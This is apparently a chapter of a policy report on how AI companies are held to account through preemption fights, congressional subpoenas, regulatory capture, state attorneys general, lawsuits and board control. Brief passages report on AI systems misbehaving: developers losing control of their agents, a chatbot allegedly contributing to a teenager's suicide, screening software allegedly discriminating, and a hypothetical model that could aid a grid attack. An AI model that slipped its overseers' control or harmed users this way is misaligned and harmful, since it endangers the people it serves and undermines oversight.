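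### Who gets to make the law

Much of the industry's political spending was meant to settle whether Congress or state legislatures have final authority over AI rules. A federal rule preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same subject. In the United States, Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute. The president can't do so by decree, though an agency sometimes can if Congress has given it the power.

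| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, inside a large budget bill | The House passed the bill by one vote |
| 1 July 2025 | A Senate version tied to federal broadband money | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | A clause in the annual defence bill | Congressional leaders left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force, but it can't repeal state laws |
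| 20 March 2026 | A White House policy framework asking Congress to preempt state laws | Congress had not done so by early December |

The 99 to 1 vote to remove the ban on state AI laws overstates support for those laws. Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, had agreed on a five-year version of the ban with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and after the deal collapsed even Cruz, the ban's leading advocate, voted to remove it. But the ban did face serious Republican opposition, including from seventeen governors who had asked Congress to drop it.

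The executive order used pressure to seek what Congress had refused to grant. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* objects that the order "explicitly challenges the will of voters across blue and red states".

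States kept legislating after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed with its stricter law in July 2026. The order may still have made some legislators more cautious, but the number of bills they decided not to write can't be known.

Without a single national rule, a developer that offers the same model in every state could face 50 different laws, and have to write 50 sets of documents and follow whichever rule is strictest. Large companies can pay lawyers to handle this, but a new one might not manage. There is also a democratic argument for a national rule. If California's law determines how companies build models for everybody, people in Texas live under a rule made by legislators they can't vote out. Congress is the only legislature that answers to voters in both states.

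Congress has no general AI law to replace the state laws it would remove. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Critics of a patchwork of state laws often cite this number, but most bills never become law, and the main duties on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois are nearly identical. States also learn from each other. Illinois was able to add audits because it had seen what California's law left out.

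The disagreement narrows once the kind of preemption is specified. A federal floor sets minimum duties and lets states add to them, while a ceiling forbids states to go further. Under a ceiling that required only a published safety framework, Illinois would lose its audits and gain nothing. If the ceiling instead required audits, embedded evaluators and large fines, most people in Illinois would be better protected than they are now, even though their legislature would have lost some power.

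If Congress overrides state laws on the promise of a later national standard, the industry has little reason to help pass that standard. The three-year override in the draft Great American AI Act would create the same problem if its federal duties turned out weak. Congress could avoid this by letting each state law lapse only when a federal duty on the same subject takes effect.

In its framework, the White House asks Congress for preemption but says little about company power. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer, both former federal officials, complain that the framework never addresses the question "Who is in charge of those in charge?" They want an expert federal agency with enforceable rules. Brookings published this attack on "Big AI" even though it receives donations from Google, Amazon and Meta.

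### Hearings and subpoenas

Congress can hold a company to account without passing a law. Its committees can call witnesses, and since 1927 the Supreme Court has accepted that they can compel evidence they need to legislate.

A subpoena is more useful to a legislative committee than an ordinary hearing. At a hearing, the chief executive usually appears voluntarily after weeks of preparation, and each member gets about five minutes to ask questions. With a subpoena, the committee can demand internal emails, test results and contracts, and question staff under oath in private for hours. A company can't withhold a document just because it contains trade secrets, and lying to a committee is a crime.

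The House Judiciary Committee's investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google from 2019 to 2020 is a good example of both the power and its limits. The committee collected nearly 1.3 million documents, including emails in which Facebook's leaders discussed buying Instagram to "neutralize a potential competitor". The FTC quoted those emails when it sued Facebook in December 2020. But Congress never passed the main bills that came out of the investigation, and the FTC lost its case five years later.

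A congressional committee can't fine a company or take a model off the market. If someone defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can refer them for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which the president's appointees run, decides whether to bring charges. The committee can also go to court, but the case may take longer than the two years a Congress lasts. Most companies comply at least partly because open defiance looks bad.

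An election can also end an investigation. In April 1994 a House subcommittee made the heads of seven tobacco companies testify, and all said under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Republicans won the House that November. The new chairman of the full committee, whose Virginia district included a large Philip Morris factory, dropped the inquiry. By 1998 lawsuits had changed the politics so much that the same chairman subpoenaed about 39,000 of the industry's documents and published them.

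### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, including the committees that issue subpoenas. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Greg Casar said before the election that a Democratic House would call AI chief executives to testify. Committees don't need the president's signature to issue subpoenas, so the new majority can use this power soonest.

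A committee could ask every large developer how often it has lost control of its agents. Asking all of them would address OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out. The committee could also demand the White House's unpublished rules for testing models before release, although the administration would probably claim that some of them are privileged.

Passing a law will be harder. On the day after the election, Hashim expected Democrats to hold perhaps 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them. President Trump, who could veto a bill, has opposed slowing AI development on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives.

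Hashim nevertheless predicts that a strong bill will pass within months. It would go further than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, by requiring tests and approval for the most powerful models, and it would preempt fewer state laws. Hashim also predicts that Trump will sign it because he hates losing and will blame the advisers who steered him. That is possible, but it is a guess about Trump's mood. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, is more cautious and expects the state patchwork to survive, with a federal standard as a possibility.

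The majority may also split, since it now includes both the party's left and moderates from states such as Kansas. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect it to fracture. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the party can't wait for the 2028 election. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht gives a practical reason to act soon: the period after the midterms is the best time to pass anything before the presidential primaries begin.

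### Regulatory capture

Even if Congress passes a strong law, AI companies may steer the rules or the regulators toward their own interests, which is known as regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler, who won a Nobel prize partly for his work on capture, thought that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes him, considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, the companies know far more than the regulators, and a few of them hold most of the resources.

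An industry can influence how it is regulated without bribing anyone. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) lists subtler routes, such as campaign finance, shared professional networks and regulators' dependence on information that the industry supplies. A regulator who used to work at a developer, and whose friends still do, may sincerely come to see a problem as the developer does.

Industries other than the regulated one can also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies. A powerful AI regulator might protect those groups from competition and so deny people cheaper legal advice, for example.

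#### What researchers have found

Regulatory capture is hard to measure because its visible effects are the same as those of persuasion. When a regulator makes a change that a company asked for, it may have done so because the company was right.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 American federal rules with the changes agencies made before issuing the final rules. Agencies tended to move towards what business commenters had asked for, and showed no similar response to other commenters. The study predates modern AI, and businesses may have sent better evidence, but a consistent pattern across many rules is more convincing than any single case.

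The evidence on AI itself is thinner. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. They grouped the answers by channel of influence and counted how many interviews mentioned each.

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
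| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. But these counts reflect the experts' worries, not actual cases of capture, and 17 interviews can't establish how common any channel is. Agenda-setting may rank first because it is the most powerful channel, or because experts can suspect it without documentary evidence.

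#### Help with a technical standard

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding test for claims of capture. The accuser should say what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted to bring this about. Most accusations establish only that the industry acted, and lobbying alone is not capture. Companies have a right to argue their case, and a legislator who never listened to them would write worse laws.

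Suppose a public committee is writing a standard for hiring software and wants makers to test each tool on 1,000 past applications. An engineer on the committee, who works for one of the makers, suggests 200 because people have to check each application by hand and the larger test would cost too much for small firms. That explanation is true, and no other member has run such a test.

Suppose that 5% of applications come from one ethnic group, and that the tool wrongly rejects a fifth of that group's applicants. A test of 200 applications would include about ten members of the group and have roughly an 11% chance of showing no errors among them. A test of 1,000 would include about 50, and the chance of missing the problem would be almost zero. The engineer's proposal would save software makers money but increase the risk to applicants, whom the committee has never met.

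The engineer may not have noticed this, so the procedure is a better guide than motive. The committee is using expertise if the engineer gives the reasons in writing, declares who pays the salary, and has no vote on the final number, and if the committee pays a statistician to check the proposal. It might still choose 200, or it might require 1,000 applications with extra help for small firms. If the maker's figure goes into the standard because nobody else in the room could challenge it, this is in effect capture, even if everyone behaved decently.

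By this test, the amendments to SB 53 are a plausible but unproven case. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that tech industry lobbying weakened the bill, and the cuts to fines and contractor protections clearly suited developers. But Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill a year earlier. Wiener may have judged that a weaker law was the best the public could get, in which case the amendments were an ordinary compromise.

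### Lobbying in Brussels

Companies lobby differently in Europe because they have less opportunity to spend money on elections there. A European political party can accept at most €18,000 a year from one donor, and super PACs have no equivalent at EU level. Lobbyists concentrate instead on the European Commission, since only it can propose most EU laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, estimated in October 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier. That is about twice what AI super PACs spent on the midterms, though it covers all the industry's concerns, not just AI.

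In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act's rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules but not the duties on general-purpose models. More than 120 civil-society groups opposed the package.

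The companies therefore got much of one request and none of the other. Carpenter and Moss's test is hard to apply here because the missing technical standards gave the Commission a good reason of its own. Employees of technology companies sit on many of the committees that write those standards. There is no evidence that they worked slowly on purpose, but an industry that helps to write the standards shouldn't automatically benefit when they are late.

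The American attempt to block state laws ended in a recorded vote, so every senator had to take a side in public. Negotiators from the EU's Parliament, Commission and governments worked out most of the Omnibus in closed meetings, so voters would struggle to find out who had insisted on which date. The EU's system limits corporate spending on elections, but it makes it harder for voters to punish anyone for the result.

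### Are legislatures too slow or too ignorant?

Many people in the industry, and some outside it, think legislatures are the wrong bodies to oversee AI. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine a model developer until August 2026. Developers released and replaced several generations of models in that time. Few legislators have technical training, and in 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had about 140 staff. Congress has since had to rely more on outsiders, many of whom work for AI companies.

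Critics are partly right that legislatures are slow, but legislatures can move quickly when their members agree. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, went from introduction to signature in about 11 months and passed the House 409 to 2. AI laws are usually delayed by disagreement, some of which comes from companies that then complain about the delay.

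Lawmakers' lack of technical knowledge is easier to fix than their disagreements. A legislature has to decide how much risk the public should bear, who has to prove what, and how large a fine should be, but it can do this without knowing how to test a model for dangerous abilities. It can leave the tests to an agency and require a yearly review, as California does with the definitions in SB 53. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to spell out what it was delegating.

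*Regulatory Markets* proposes that governments set the goals and license private regulators, which would compete to supervise AI companies. Officials would then oversee perhaps five or ten regulators in a field instead of 1,000 companies. This could bring in expertise that governments can't afford to hire. But the paper acknowledges that the private regulators would sell their services to the companies they supervised and might help those companies cheat, much as auditors did in Gujarat.

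Congress could also rebuild its own source of advice on technology. The former Office of Technology Assessment cost a little over $20 million a year, less than the two main AI networks spent on the Bores primary.

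## State attorneys general, courts and control inside the company

Some checks on AI companies are much older than AI and don't require new AI laws. A state attorney general can supervise charities and sue businesses that deceive the public, an injured person can go to court, and a board of directors can dismiss a chief executive.

### Why two states could question OpenAI's plans

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money. The nonprofit controlled this arm, and investors could take only a limited profit from it. By autumn 2024, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control.

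A charity's beneficiaries are often too many or too scattered to defend their own interests, so the state does it for them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents these beneficiaries in Delaware, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

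In April 2025 a group including former OpenAI employees and law professors asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. A coalition of California charities wanted the state to go further and move OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent charity. In a letter to California that May, OpenAI (2025) replied that many of its critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". By then it had dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, after pressure from the two attorneys general.

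Both states let a revised restructuring go ahead in October 2025, on these main conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
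- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, stays off the for-profit's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
- Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter must also stay off the for-profit's board.

The critics therefore kept the nonprofit in charge, as the first group had asked. They did not get an independent charity, and the limit on investors' profits disappeared. The Foundation was left with about 26% of the business. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, and would survive the sale of that 26% stake.

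### How the states check

The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires senior managers of the for-profit to be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board to be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. The state can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense.

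The agreement contains no fines, and the notice period doesn't give California a veto. To block a change, the state would have to persuade a judge. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, seemed ready to go to court. She told Delaware Public Media, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit" (*Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, 2025).

The condition on separate directors is the weakest. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the agreement's first year, finds that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board. OpenAI kept its promise about six weeks before the deadline, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined as the second separate director in September 2026. But if the Foundation had to overrule the business, most of its directors would be overruling a board they also sit on. They would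 also have to decide whether a disputed launch date was a safety question, where only the mission counts, or an ordinary business question.

The states still had to investigate the Hugging Face hack despite the meetings. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware issued a subpoena after California did, about a year after Delaware approved the restructuring.

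### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, sued over its shift towards profit. He also owns a competitor, xAI. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

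Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI argued that the harm behind his first claim occurred before 5 August 2021, The American Bazaar reports, and the jury agreed. Nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested this would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, according to Tom's Hardware.

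Deadlines like these help a company that changes gradually. In 2019 a lawsuit would have looked premature because OpenAI could say that the nonprofit was still in charge, and by 2024 it was too late to sue. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a comparable claim, which is a good reason not to rely on donors to enforce charities' promises.

The suit failed, but documents from the case show that Sam Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's dealings.

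### Suing over deception

Attorneys general cannot use charity law against Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX, which were never charities, but consumer protection law covers all of them. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Florida has sued OpenAI, and Altman personally, alleging that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

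California's suit over the Hugging Face hack relies on two laws that predate SB 53 by decades. The first forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure conditions when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. The second covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community.

The law on deception allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so *F* in the deterrence formula depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $25,000 if the court counted ten misleading statements, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users, which is 2,500 times the maximum SB 53 allows for one violation.

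The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. Ten local governments in California used the same theory against lead paint makers and won a $305 million settlement in 2019, but that was 19 years after the first complaint. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected the theory in an opioid case.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of obstruction, alleging that it answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published technical reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. No court has tested either account. But a judge can now order OpenAI to produce documents and punish it if it refuses,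 so the lawsuit may uncover more than the investigation did.

### How a lawsuit reached a software vendor

New York City's hiring law puts no duty on the companies that make hiring software. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued one of them, Workday, under ordinary discrimination law, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software, and all of them had turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

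*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) reports that Workday argued it only provided software, while employers assumed the vendor was handling compliance. If both were right, neither Workday nor the employers would be accountable to Mobley.

Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and the "agents" of employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be an agent, because employers had allegedly let its software reject applicants, which is normally the employer's job. The maker of a spreadsheet that a recruiter uses to sort candidates would not be an agent, because the recruiter still makes the decision. The reasoning is persuasive, since otherwise an employer could hand its screening to a vendor that no applicant could sue.

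In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age claim. Workday objected that this could require contacting hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. In July the judge ordered Workday to identify the customers that had switched on certain AI features. No audit under New York's law had produced such a list, though this one went to Mobley's lawyers, not the public.

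The suit had not reached trial by early 2026, three years after Mobley filed it, and no court had decided whether the software discriminates. But a private lawsuit doesn't need a regulator's support, so Mobley's could continue even after President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases about rules that harm one group without any intent to discriminate.

### The Character.AI settlement

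In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide that February after months of intense conversations with one of the chatbots. She also sued Google, which had since hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

The companies argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case go ahead, including the claim that Character.AI had sold a defective product. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms.

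Two months before the settlement, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuits were probably one reason, though politicians and regulators were also pressing the company. Because the case settled, no jury considered whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death, and the next family will have to prove its case from the beginning.

### What limits lawsuits

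Proving cause is often the hardest part. A person in distress may have several troubles besides a chatbot, and a court has to ask what would have happened without it. With hiring software, discrimination can result from how several parts are combined. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes a résumé-reading tool that shows no bias alone but contributes to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking tool and cut-off score. The makers of both tools and the employer can each show that their own part works properly.

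Many users have also given up their right to go to court. OpenAI's terms for American consumers, for example, have required private arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days, and have barred group claims. If a faulty product cost 100,000 people $200 each, they would lose $20 million in total, but few would spend days pursuing $200 alone. These clauses generally bind only people who accepted the terms, so they don't prevent an attorney general, or a job applicant who never used the product, from suing.

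Settlements can hide what a case uncovered. In Musk's separate lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI, Apple settled, and the judge refused to let even OpenAI see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). Settling is often right for the person suing, who gets money without years of appeals, but other people at risk from the same product may learn nothing from the case.

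Delay helps companies here as it does in antitrust cases. By the time a jury hears Mobley's case, Workday may have replaced the tools that rejected him.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive?

A board can act much faster than a court. Whether it will depends on who chooses the directors.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | The for-profit's board, which the Foundation can replace |
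| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven, the founders choose three | The board, if the trust's four directors agree |
| Meta | Shareholders, with about 61% of votes held by Mark Zuckerberg in 2025 | In practice, only Zuckerberg himself |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, with about 79% of votes held by Musk before it bought xAI | In practice, only Musk himself |

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but has that much power because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Meta's board could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace the board. At Meta and SpaceX, the board reviews due in January under the White House accord will therefore go to directors who depend on the person they are supposed to supervise.

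Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission against profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group that includes the former central banker Ben Bernanke, elects and can remove four directors. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). Any four of them can direct that vote and so elect the other three directors. People who bought shares in the November 2026 offering can't outvote the founders.

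The trust also has limited power over one of its four seats. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a committee of the board can object to the trust's nominee for that seat, or to a removal without cause, and put the decision to a vote of the employees.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023, but they still decided who ran the company. On 17 November four of the six directors on its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were legally entitled to dismiss him. Investors had no seats on the board, and Microsoft, the largest of them, found out just before the public did.

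Within three days of Altman's firing, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board appointed two interim chief executives in succession. On the fifth day it agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

OpenAI's directors could replace Altman as chief executive, but they couldn't make engineers work for his successor or make Microsoft take their side. They never explained their decision in detail, so employees had little reason to support them. Many employees also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

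The board had also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. It also found that his conduct had not required his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

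The people who reversed the directors' decision had shares to sell or billions invested, and only the directors had a legal duty to the mission. Still, the directors may have been wrong, and the employees may have corrected their mistake. The nonprofit's most serious attempt to use its power lasted five days. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

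The 2025 conditions protect the Foundation's legal powers, but employees can still quit in protest. To make an executive's dismissal last, a board would need a successor ready and enough evidence to persuade some of the staff and at least one large investor.

### Does insulation protect the mission?

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, and that fixing the problem would take three months and cost $3 billion in sales. Shareholders at an ordinary listed company could vote out the directors who approved the delay, but Anthropic's shareholders couldn't, because the trust and the founders choose the whole board. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.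 If so, it will need that protection.

Zuckerberg could approve the same delay without fearing for his job, but he could also refuse it, and no shareholder could overrule him. Founder control protects safety only as long as the founder wants it, and he may later prefer speed.

Critics say both arrangements remove a check on management. Ordinary shareholders can stop a chief executive from wasting money or favouring his own investments, and Altman's stakes in OpenAI's suppliers show why someone should have that power. But shareholders are a poor check on danger to outsiders, since they would bear much of the cost of a delay and little of the harm from a reckless release. The control that Anthropic's investors gave up was therefore less of a safety check than it might seem.

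A trust should be better than a founder at protecting a mission, because its members have a duty to the mission and, at Anthropic, no shares in the company. But they choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust was not public in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). In Bovens's terms, Anthropic's management answers to a forum, but it is hard to say who the trust answers to. Under Delaware law, the public can't sue if the directors neglect the mission. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can, which for a listed company means at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

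The trust also has to use its power. In October one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the start of that month, the chief executive could break a tie.
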